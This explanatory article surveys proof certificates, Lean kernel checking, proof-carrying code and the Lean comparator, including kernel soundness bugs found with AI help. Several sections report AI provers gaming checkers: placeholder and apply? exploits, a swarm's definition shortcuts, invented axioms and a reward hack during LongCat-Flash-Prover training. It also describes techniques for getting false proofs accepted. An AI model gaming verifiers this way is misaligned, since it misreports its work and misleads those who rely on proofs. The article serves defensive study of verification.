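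Alethe is a common format for complete SMT proofs. According to *PICID* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, an Alethe proof consists of assumptions taken from the problem and steps that each name a rule and its premises. Like a SAT proof, it ends with the empty clause. Carcara, which is written in Rust, can check these proofs. It is not formally verified, but it is much smaller than the tools that produce them.

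These certificates are far too long for people to read. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a Verus program of about 35 lines that replaces the last element of one list with the contents of another. Z3's proof for it is 10,003 lines long, and about 82% of the proof is low-level steps, such as showing that a term equals itself.

A valid certificate can still be for the wrong problem, like those from the faulty solver that Philipp found. His checker therefore follows the proof backwards from the empty clause and checks that every assumption it relies on is in the original query. If one isn't, the checker reports that the proof refutes only the assumptions it lists, and Philipp doesn't count the query as certified. He also extended Z3 to write certificates and to mark as a hole any step it could not justify. The check always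 fails if the proof depends on a hole, so the method is incomplete but doesn't let a false claim through.

### Replaying a certificate in a proof assistant

A proof assistant can run a verified checker on a solver's certificate or translate the certificate into a proof of its own. SMTCoq uses a checker that its developers have proved correct inside Rocq. If the checker accepts the certificate, the goal becomes a theorem. Lean-SMT instead translates each step of the certificate into a step of a Lean proof, as Sledgehammer does for Isabelle. *Lean-SMT* (2025) explains the choice of translation. Running a checker inside a proof assistant requires the assistant to compute quickly, which Rocq does and Lean doesn't. Whenever the certificate format changes, developers must prove the checker correct again, whereas they only have to change how a translator handles the affected steps. A faulty translator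 also cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks the resulting proof.

Replay often fails, mainly because solvers do not record everything they do. *crush* (2026) presents a Lean tool that sends obligations to cvc5 and replays its Alethe proofs. Replay alone closed 241 obligations. Most failures occurred because cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable" but could not produce a complete Alethe proof. The tool then guided a new proof search inside Lean with the facts that cvc5 had needed. Together, the two methods closed 693 obligations, compared with 431 for Lean-SMT.

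Bolan and colleagues relied on replay in a mathematical project that settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Instead of trusting the output of automated provers such as Vampire, they rebuilt the proofs in Lean. Errors can also arise when users state a problem for the prover. Prover9, another automated prover, treats a variable without a quantifier as ranging over the whole formula. Some participants overlooked this and had Prover9 prove the wrong statement, which led to several false proofs of the only implication that the project had left open for finite structures. Replaying a proof in Lean against the original statement protects against such mistakes, because Lean rejects a proof of a different statement.

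Lean's `bv_decide` tactic combines these ideas for fixed-width integers. It uses bit-blasting, which turns a goal into a SAT problem with one true-or-false variable for each bit. Addition becomes the column-by-column rule from the `add` example, so one clause for each column requires the outgoing carry to be 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1. An external SAT solver then looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, `bv_decide` uses the solver's result to construct a proof for Lean to check.

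If the solver finds a counterexample, it may be spurious, because it refutes only the formula that the solver received, which may leave out information from the original problem. In an example from the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, an unknown function *g* maps bytes to bytes, *d* equals the bitwise "or" of *a* and *b*, and the top two bits of *g*(*d*) are 0. The goal is to show that the second-highest bit of *g*(*a* or *b*) is 0. This is true because *g* receives the same byte both times. But on its own, `bv_decide` represents the two results as unrelated variables, and the solver finds values that violate the goal. The tactic succeeds when it runs inside `grind`, a more general tactic that first works out that the two results are equal.

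The same release notes describe a fault in Lean's proof automation. When an integer expression was structured differently from its polynomial representation, `grind` and the arithmetic tactic `lia` could produce a proof that the kernel rejected. The fault only made some proofs fail. A comparable fault in a solver that reports only "unsatisfiable" might go unnoticed.

### Checking the obligation generator

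A certificate shows that an obligation is true, but the obligation may still be the wrong one for the program. Proving a whole obligation generator correct would be a large task, and every update could invalidate the proof. An alternative is to check each run, as Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers did for Boogie, the intermediate language through which Dafny passes programs to its solver. Boogie's verifier cuts the loops, replaces assignments with assumptions about new variables, and produces a formula. For each successful run, their version also produces an Isabelle proof that the program is correct if the formula is valid. The generator's code can stay unverified, because a bug in it makes the proof fail for the affected programs.

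Verus translates Rust code in several stages into AIR, a small language of statements and assertions, and then turns the AIR into queries for Z3. Philipp validated this last stage. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, formalized AIR in Isabelle and wrote a validator that recomputes the proof obligation from Verus's log and compares it with the query Verus sent. The certificate checkers then check the same query text.

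All 3,726 queries in the test passed both the validation and the certificate check. The extra work took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus itself, which took 1,405. But the queries came from 17 small examples and the three checkers the agents had written, and Philipp notes that the success rate may not hold for other people's code. The translation from Rust to AIR is also still unchecked.

This validator's formal account of AIR went through six independent reviews. Four of them found serious faults, although the validator had reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a spurious query containing an unusual symbol that the validator and the certificate checker read differently. The system reported the query as both validated and certified. The agents fixed the fault by making both programs split text into symbols in the same way, then compared them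 on two million generated inputs and found no disagreements.

The choice of method determines which programs could let a false obligation, or the wrong obligation, through:

| Method | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|
| Solver's answer alone | The generator and the solver |
| Certificate with an unverified checker, such as Carcara | The generator and the checker |
| Certificate with a verified checker, such as Philipp's | The unvalidated parts of the generator, the tools that verified and compiled the checker, and any unverified code that reads the files |
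| Replay in a proof assistant | The kernel, and the generator unless it also proves its own work |

### What a kernel checks

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, called a proof term, just as 5 is a value of the type of integers. A proof that *A* implies *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The proof of the midpoint obligation is therefore a function that takes `lo`, `hi` and *n*, together with proofs of the three assumptions, and returns a proof that *m* is within bounds.

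The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement of the theorem. If a faulty tactic supplies a proof of `lo` ≤ `hi` where the term needs a proof of `hi` ≤ *n* − 1, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the term.

Comparing types can require computation. For example, Lean's library contains the theorem that *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1 for all natural numbers. Its proof is only a function that takes *n* and *m* and returns `rfl`, the proof that a thing equals itself. To accept it, the kernel must unfold the definition of addition until both sides are the same. Its test for such equalities is sound but incomplete, so the kernel can reject a proof that is valid in principle.

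A proof can also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The placeholder `sorry` works by adding one. Users therefore need to know which axioms a theorem depends on and whether it is the theorem they asked for. A comparator is a tool that checks both.

### Checking the same proof with another kernel

A proof term is data, so a different program can recheck it. Lean can export a theorem to a text file, along with every definition and theorem it depends on. The external checker reads this file and never runs the author's tactics. The format is verbose because each part of each expression has its own numbered entry. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread opened by Breitner (2026), one participant reported that the theorem about *n* + (*m* + 1) takes 572 lines. Another pointed out that the code that parses the file is part of the trusted base, since it could change what a theorem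 means.

The best-known external checkers are nanoda, which has fewer than 5,000 lines of Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. In January 2026, a participant in the thread noted that nanoda checked Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in little more than half the time the official kernel needed.

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena runs such checkers on a shared collection of good and bad proofs. A checker can accept a proof, reject it or decline to give a verdict, for instance because it doesn't support some feature. A decline is like a solver's "unknown": it doesn't count for or against the proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* lists the results for one recent checker, also written in Rust:

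| Correct verdict | Tests | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 150 | 147 | 0 | 3 |
| Reject | 97 | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| Either | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The tests include Mathlib, which kiota checked in about 37 minutes. It declined another large proof, about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, after seven minutes.

For 30 of the tests, the Arena allows either verdict. Breitner explained in February 2026 that there was no clear specification for an external checker. If the official kernel is the standard, other checkers have to copy its quirks and incompleteness. For example, nanoda early on accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody could have used this to prove anything false, but the official kernel rejected it, so nanoda's author added the missing check.

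A checker that rejects 95 bad proofs doesn't make the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, but it may still be unsound. Kernels do have soundness bugs, and Lean 4.34.0 alone removed three ways of proving a contradiction.

### From a proof to the truth

If a sound kernel accepts a proof, the statement is provable in a particular theory *T*. For Lean, *T* is its type theory plus any axioms the proof uses. The statement could still be false if *T* proves false statements, but for many claims about programs, it is enough that *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why this holds for safety claims, which are claims that no run of a program reaches a bad state.

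Let Bad(*x*, *s*) mean that the program reaches a bad state within *s* steps on input *x*. Anyone can determine whether this is true by running the program for *s* steps. The safety claim is that Bad(*x*, *s*) is false for all *x* and *s*. Suppose that *T* proves the claim but the claim is false:

1. Since the claim is false, some input *x*₀ leads to a bad state within some number of steps *s*₀.
2. That run is a finite computation. *T* includes basic arithmetic, so it can reproduce the computation and prove Bad(*x*₀, *s*₀).
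3. *T* also proves that Bad(*x*, *s*) is false for all *x* and *s*, and so for *x*₀ and *s*₀.
4. *T* therefore proves both a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

So if *T* is consistent, every safety claim it proves is true. One such claim is that a binary search program never reads outside the array. If that were false, the program would use an invalid index at some step on some particular array, and *T* could prove this by calculation, contradicting the claim it had already proved.

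The argument works only for claims that a finite run could refute. The claim that a program always stops is different, because a counterexample would be a run that never ends, and no finite part of a run can show that. A consistent theory can prove a false claim of this kind. If *T* is consistent, adding the axiom that *T* is inconsistent produces another consistent theory, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so *T* cannot refute the new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in *T* will eventually stop, but the program never will. For claims like this, *T* has to be sound, which is a stronger requirement than consistency.

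Authors can often avoid the problem by proving a limit on running time. The measure for binary search starts at *n* and falls with every pass, so the loop makes at most *n* passes. A single run with *n* + 1 passes would refute this limit, so it is a safety claim, and it is true if the system used to prove it is consistent.

Extra axioms can undermine the argument. Suppose an author adds a false axiom that all numbers have some property that can be checked by calculation. *T* can prove that a particular number lacks the property, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that an unsafe program is safe.

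The consistency of *T* also cannot be proved once and for all. A stronger theory may prove it, but then that theory's consistency is in question. Kang and Kim nevertheless consider proofs worthwhile, because they let users rely on a single assumption for all the programs, the consistency of *T*, instead of trusting that each new program is safe with only tests to support it.

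## Checking code and proofs from an untrusted author

A sound kernel rejects invalid proofs, but an untrusted author can still send a valid proof of the wrong statement. The receiver therefore has to decide what must be proved. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method for doing this with compiled programs, called proof-carrying code.

### Proof-carrying code

The receiver first sets a policy, for example that a program never reads outside its arrays. The author sends a program and a proof. The receiver uses its own generator to derive proof obligations from the program, checks that the proof establishes them, and then runs exactly the code it checked. The author may also send hints such as loop invariants, because a false hint only makes the proof fail.

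The receiver's generator computes the obligations *G*(*c*) from code *c* under the policy. The receiver accepts *c* with proof *p* only if *p* proves *G*(*c*). If the checker and the generator are both sound, any code the receiver accepts meets the policy, even if somebody altered it on the way.

Suppose the program is binary search over unbounded integers, and the policy is that every array read stays within bounds. An attacker who intercepts the program and its proof has these options:

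| Attacker's change | Effect on the obligations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read *a*[`mid` + *n*] instead of *a*[`mid`] | One obligation now requires `mid` + *n* < *n*, which is false | Rejection, because no valid proof exists |
| Write `lo` := `mid` + 2 instead of `mid` + 1 | The obligations change but are still true | Rejection if the old proof no longer fits. With a new proof, acceptance of a program that misses some values but stays within bounds |
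| Replace the proof | None | Rejection if the new proof is invalid, no harm if it is valid |
| Attach a weaker policy | None, because the receiver uses its own | No effect |

The attacker can thus get a worse program accepted, but not one that breaks the policy.

The proof can be much shorter than a full proof term. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that the code's author only needs to send enough hints for a specialised checker to rebuild the proof efficiently. For type safety, the hints can be type annotations and the checker can be an ordinary type checker, as in Java's verification of compiled code. Proof-carrying code shows only that a compiled program meets the policy, not that it behaves like its source. For such a policy, a formally verified checker run by the receiver gives guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler.

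Policies can also restrict the order of events. A policy might forbid a phone app to open a network connection after reading the contacts. A monitor built into the app can enforce this by tracking the app's calls and stopping forbidden ones, but the phone's owner then has to know that the app's author built it in correctly. Dam and Lundblad (2010), in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, have the author send annotations that relate the app's monitor to a trusted one. The receiver inserts its own copy of the trusted monitor and checks the resulting proof obligations. An app that enforced a different policy would fail this check. Dam and Lundblad built a loader that runs on a mobile device. *Keel* (2026) applies the approach to BPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel, and puts a formally verified proof checker in the kernel.

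### Proofs for code completions

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) proposed the same arrangement in *Vision Paper* for code completions, the snippets that a language model suggests to a programmer. The company that runs the model has large computers but is untrusted, while the user's modest computer is enough to check a proof.

Most users can't write specifications in formal logic, so they choose from a list of safety properties, such as "no file path contains '..'", which refers to the parent folder. The chosen property becomes a precondition on every function that could violate it, such as those that open or write files. The model has to write code that provably meets the precondition at each call. Dafny checks each call separately, so it can verify a snippet before the rest of the program exists. The method assumes that code can affect the outside world only through these functions.

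The case study's only task was to append a file name from an outside source to the path of a fixed folder. When the prompt for Python code specified no safety property, GPT-4 wrote a function that simply joined the two, so a file name containing ".." could lead out of the folder. For the Dafny version, the researchers added preconditions to the function that joins paths. GPT-4's first attempt passed verification and cost about 11 cents.

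GPT-4 satisfied the obligation by giving its own function a precondition that the file name is safe. The caller must then ensure that the name is safe, but an unverified caller can ignore this requirement. A precondition that no file name could meet would also have satisfied the obligation, so Kamran and colleagues checked that the preconditions were consistent. They also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand. The study shows that the arrangement can work on a simple task with a 2023 model, but one task is little evidence of how often it would work.

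### Four ways for an accepted file to fall short

In proof-carrying code, the receiver computes the statement that needs a proof. But somebody who asks a language model for a Lean proof often gets back a single file with the statement, the definitions and the proof, and may accept it because it compiles. The author then controls much of what the receiver should control. Such a file can fail to prove the request in four ways:

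| Failure | Example for binary search | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A step left unproved | The proof that "not found" is correct contains a placeholder | List the axioms behind the finished theorem, since Lean's placeholder works by adding one |
| An added axiom | The file assumes that every array is sorted | Permit only axioms on a list fixed in advance |
| An altered statement or definition | The file redefines "holds" so that no index ever holds *x*, and the program always returns −1 | Compare the statement, and every definition it uses, with the receiver's own copy |
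| Trust extended to compiled code | The proof runs a compiled program and treats the output as a fact | Leave the axioms this requires off the permitted list |

The author can do any of this unintentionally. The model behind CryptoProver's 11 invented axioms, for example, had been asked only to finish the proofs.

### Steps left unproved

Searching a Lean file for the placeholder `sorry` doesn't find every missing step. Lean versions before 4.20 had a fault in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. The tactic could report success without the usual placeholder warning, even though no theorem had passed the normal kernel check (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). The paper identifies at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, that were accepted because of this fault. One was for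 a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) provide a larger count in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on the 659 problems in PutnamBench. In one set-up, the model wrote whole proofs independently. In the other, a tree search proposed intermediate steps and concentrated on the promising ones. They counted only proofs that compiled and passed a scan for placeholders, then had Lean list the axioms each theorem depended on.

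| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Relied on a placeholder | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit also reduced tree search's lead over whole-proof sampling from 26 problems to 15 with 128 attempts. The share of successes that were false was about the same for both methods, 43% and 44%, so tree search seems to have increased genuine and false successes alike.

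The figure of 19 out of 44 comes from the same model as the three earlier proofs and, as far as Vamshi and Yang could tell, the same fault, which was still present in the version of Lean they used. The same audit found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, on any of four benchmarks, so the figure should not be read as a general error rate. DeepSeek's model also used the trick on physics problems, but none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacked the knowledge of physics needed to write the surrounding Lean code.

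### Reading the axiom list

Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, so a fourth deserves attention. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in September 2026 with a joke, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It presents a short file that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct, although the only known proofs of the theorem are extremely long.

The trick relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function, used by the kernel, and a faster compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled version returned the whole text. The file obtained the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. The two results contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

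The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. Lean's axiom list exposed the problem because it included the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` had added. The Lean team fixed the mismatch between the definition and its compiled code within five days, but it had affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Other such mismatches may remain.

A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues name the axiom behind `native_decide` as `Lean.ofReduceBool`, but the extra axiom in the file from Trail of Bits had a different name, derived from the theorem's. A script that searched only for `Lean.ofReduceBool` would have missed it, while one that permitted only the three standard axioms would have caught both.

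The receiver also has to produce the list of axioms in a way the author can't influence. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. A participant in the discussion thread *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) pointed out that a file can even change what the command for listing axioms prints.

### Altered statements and definitions

A clean axiom list doesn't show that the theorem is the intended one. Rute gives the example of a file that makes Lean read the plus sign as multiplication. The theorem 1 + 0 = 0 then has a valid proof, since 1 times 0 is 0. The file compiles, a recheck with the kernel succeeds, and the axiom list is clean. Lean also prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly checked a statement about multiplication, but a reader would take the printed statement to be about addition.

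AI agents have used shortcuts of this type. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that a research swarm, a large group of agents working together, had 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. The figure comes from a case study of cheating and whistleblowing in such swarms by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026). The paper also cites Vamshi and Yang's 19 out of 44. An axiom list exposed those 19 proofs, but it would not have exposed the 34 tasks, because their shortcut changed the meaning of the statement, not the proof. The 34 tasks come from a single swarm, so they show that the problem can be common but not how common it usually is.

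### The comparator, step by step

In May 2025, Rute proposed an official tool that would recheck proofs in a trusted kernel, track their axioms and compare their statements with a reference. Two people had already built prototypes. The organisation that develops Lean later released such a tool, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes how it works:

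1. **Reference statement.** The receiver writes a file that states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The author supplies a second file with the same theorem and a real proof.
2. **Isolated build.** The comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer. The author's file can write to little more than the project's build folder.
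3. **Export.** Another program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled files to text. The comparator avoids loading compiled files directly, because a malicious one might attack the program that reads it.
4. **Statement match.** The comparator checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, is the same in both files. The redefined plus sign fails here.
5. **Axiom list.** The comparator traces everything the proof depends on and rejects any axiom that the receiver has not permitted. Placeholders, invented axioms and results from `native_decide` fail here.
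6. **Kernel replay.** Lean's kernel checks the author's definitions and proofs again. The receiver can also have nanoda check them, in which case a false proof gets through only if both kernels have soundness bugs that let it pass.

These steps restore the division of labour in proof-carrying code, in which the receiver controls the statement and the author chooses the proof. The receiver still has to trust the reference file, everything it imports and the sandbox. The receiver also must not have compiled the author's file on the same machine earlier, because that file could have rewritten the reference statement. A receiver who doesn't trust the sandbox can get the compiled files from elsewhere, as long as this doesn't expose the checking machine.

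Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the comparator does not address the `apply?` fault, because the fault operated below the level of tactics. This is hard to reconcile with the comparator's documented steps. The statement match should fail if the theorem never reached the compiled file, and the axiom check should fail if the theorem reached it with a placeholder. The criticism applies better to lean4checker, an older tool that replays proofs but, as Rute notes, doesn't check that the requested theorem is among them.

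The comparator offers less protection when the receiver leaves a definition for the author to fill in. It checks that the new definition has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms, but it has no reference to compare the contents with. For example, a receiver might ask whether a conjecture is true and leave a blank for "true" or "false". The author could fill the blank with the conjecture and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Lean therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a task leaves a definition open.

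Tasks in which the author writes both the program and the proof also leave a definition for the author to fill in. Here the theorem limits the author's choices, because the program has to meet the specification. But a Lean theorem is about a mathematical function, and the program that runs may behave differently. One participant in Rute's thread imagined a student asked to write a program that returns a prime larger than *n*. The student could prove that such a function exists without saying how to compute it, then hand in a program of the right type that runs forever. The developer of SafeVerify, one of the two prototypes, responded by banning the Lean keywords that make such cases possible, which he called a hack.

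A second language model can help with the further check. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), a reviewer that has not seen the first model's conversation gets the exact theorem from a separate tool and looks for hidden placeholders and changes to the statement. It must also compile the proof and return a digital fingerprint of the file with its verdict. If anyone edits the file after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches. Because the reviewer's verdict is not a proof, it can supplement a comparator but not replace one.

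### Verdicts as training rewards

Many models learn to write proofs by reinforcement learning. The model attempts large numbers of problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that were rewarded. If a checker's verdict determines the reward, a shortcut that gets past the checker is rewarded as much as a real proof.

A simple calculation shows how fast a shortcut can spread. Suppose a model uses the shortcut in a fraction *q* of its attempts and it always works, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The share of rewarded attempts that use the shortcut is:

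*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

With *q* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.05, this is about 2%. If the model's next attempts follow the same proportions as its rewarded ones, the share of shortcuts among all attempts rises from 0.1% to 2%, then 29%, then 89%. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1/*s*, so they grow fastest on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction. The model doesn't need to plan any deception because, as Rute notes, it can stumble on a fault through millions of random attempts and then learn to repeat what worked.

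The developers of another prover saw this happen. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a sudden surge in the model's success rate around the 80th step of training. The reward had required only that the file compile and that the target theorem keep its definition. The model could change everything around the theorem, including commands and helper definitions, and it had learned to cheat that way. The developers added a program that analyses the structure of each file and rejects known forms of cheating, then resumed training from the 80th step. They compared the two resulting models on 1,024 training problems:

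| Checks passed | Old reward (step 100) | Corrected reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| And the target theorem is unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| And the file contains no known form of cheating | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model appeared to solve 98% of the problems under the old checks, compared with 69% for the other model, but the stricter check lowered these figures to 28% and 49%. The true figures may differ somewhat, because a check for known forms of cheating can miss new ones.

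In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey objected that a full kernel replay takes too long to include in a training loop. He also said it was unclear whether false rewards had made DeepSeek's model worse or only inflated its reported results. The LongCat experiment suggests that false rewards can make a model worse, since the model trained on the corrected reward produced 499 apparently valid proofs and the other produced only 286, although this was a single training run. Only attempts that already compile need the stricter checks, which limits the added time. Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms of every compiled proof from three models on four benchmarks. A full replay takes longer than listing axioms, but developers could reserve it for a random sample of the proofs that earn a reward. This would not stop every false reward, but it could reveal a new shortcut before it becomes common in the model's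 attempts.

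## Errors in proof kernels and how they were found

Anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted author relies on the kernel that checks them, and kernels have bugs. The standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug is to prove False, because anything follows from False, including that a faulty program meets its specification. In 2026 language models began to find such bugs, and between 22 July and 21 August Lean's developers released fixes for eight.

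### Early faults in Lean 4

Lean 4's kernel had a soundness bug in its arithmetic in 2022. In principle, Lean builds every natural number by repeatedly adding 1 to 0. This is too slow for large numbers, so the kernel has separate, fast routines for arithmetic. Each routine must give the same results as Lean's definition of that operation.

A forerunner of the 2022 bug came to light in January 2021, when Himmel posted a one-line proof of False that a test build of Lean 4 accepted (*Contradiction?*, 2021). Lean defines the remainder of 1 divided by 0 as 1, but the build also accepted that it is 0. The proof used no axioms, so the axiom list did not reveal the problem. Mario Carneiro, who develops the external checker lean4lean, posted the location of the bug seven minutes after Himmel's post.

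Two years later, Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, showed that the kernel could run a compiled function and use its output in a proof without any axiom appearing in the list. His function returned true or false at random, so the kernel could accept that it was true at one step and false at another. The proof worked about one time in four. He suggested making the operation an axiom so that the list would show it. The list showed such an axiom by the time Trail of Bits published its joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company came across the fault behind that proof while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and stresses that it was not a kernel bug.

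In January 2026, Hanson found that a program inside a Lean file could pass the kernel a number in a form that safe Lean code never produces (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The kernel's arithmetic then confirmed two contradictory comparisons, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel, lean4checker and SafeVerify all accepted the proof. The comparator did not, because converting the compiled files to text turned the malformed number into an ordinary one.

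Hanson was unsure whether this counted as a soundness bug. Henrik Böving, who works on the comparator, answered that the kernel assumes all its data comes from safe Lean code, which keeps it fast for honest users. He expected attackers to find other ways to violate that assumption and thought the problem would be very hard to fix inside the kernel. Lean's developers now state whether each soundness bug affects users of the comparator. The comparator protects against bugs that require a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, but some other bugs survive the conversion to text.

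### Language models start to search

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in several proof checkers. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the Rocq search had better expert hints, so the gap between Rocq and Lean may partly reflect the quality of the hints.

By July, Patrick Hulin had found a bug in the official kernel with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. The kernel checked definitions and theorems for stray variables, but not opaque constants, whose values Lean hides from later proofs. An attacker would need a malicious program in the kernel's own process to exploit this, so the bug did not affect the comparator.

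### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. It has been an open question for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

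In an account quoted at length in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean team attributes this to two unrelated bugs. The one in Lean's kernel concerned data types nested inside other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that combines the two. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their fields mentions. Such a parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. Ordinary Lean source can't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter. Triggering it requires a program that passes the declaration directly to the kernel.

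The older version of nanoda did check the phantom position, but it had a separate bug: when an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof put such an expression in the phantom position, where Lean's kernel did not check it and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | nanoda fixes its bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported |
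| 25 July | Kumar publishes the "disproof" |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a small proof of False and reports the kernel bug |
| 28 July, one hour later | Lean's developers propose a fix, which Breitner reviews |
| 28 July | Lean 4.32.2 contains the fix |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even when the comparator ran with Lean's kernel alone, and recommends the latest nanoda to anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs. The kernel bug also affected lean4lean, a separate program, because its treatment of data types was ported from the official kernel and lacked the same check.

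It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two bugs. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug became public shortly before his proof, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner hypothesizes that both discoveries came when they did because models strong enough to find the kernel bug had just become available.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory to a security mailing list, Brossard (2026) criticised the Lean project for having no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Gopinathan's small proof of False was therefore public for about an hour before a fix existed. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with a corrected kernel.

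### Three faults found by OpenAI's models

The Collatz case led to a wider review. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz "disproof", and a sixth fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six add checks or correct faults with no known effect on soundness. Two of the five bugs, the Collatz bug and a failure to recognise some propositions as propositions, got past the comparator if it used only Lean's kernel.

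Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more soundness bugs, which he had found with the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared on 21 August in version 4.33.1, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*. Version 4.34.0 also includes them, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes them more briefly. Triggering any of the bugs requires a deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to people who check only their own proofs.

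| Fault | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to an equality question could depend on earlier questions | Accepted a false proof | Rejected both known exploits | Not stated |
| The kernel treated an expression it could not classify as "not a proposition" | Accepted a false proof | Accepted the same proof | Believed unaffected |
| A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Could accept a false proof on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected | Not stated, but it is written in Lean and so depends on the same runtime |

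The first fault arose because the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, to avoid repeating work. The kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it may confirm that *A* = *B* and *B* = *C* but fail to confirm that *A* = *C*. With grouping, the kernel accepted *A* = *C* once it had confirmed the other two equalities. That result was correct, but the same check could now fail or succeed depending on which checks had run before it.

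A crafted input used this fault to corrupt a recursor, the rule that the kernel generates for each data type so that functions and proofs can use recursion. The recursor's type no longer matched the way it computed, which made False provable. The kernel now stores each answer separately, so an answer depends only on the two expressions. An OpenAI agent had built two exploits from the fault. Both also fail the checks in lean-inductive-models, a new tool by Breitner.

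The second fault was in the check that prevents data from being extracted from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if extraction were allowed, one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore tests whether an expression is a proof before allowing an extraction. Previously, if it couldn't simplify the expression's type far enough to tell, it allowed the extraction; now it rejects the expression. The developers had to make this repair twice, because another part of the kernel contained a copy of the old test.

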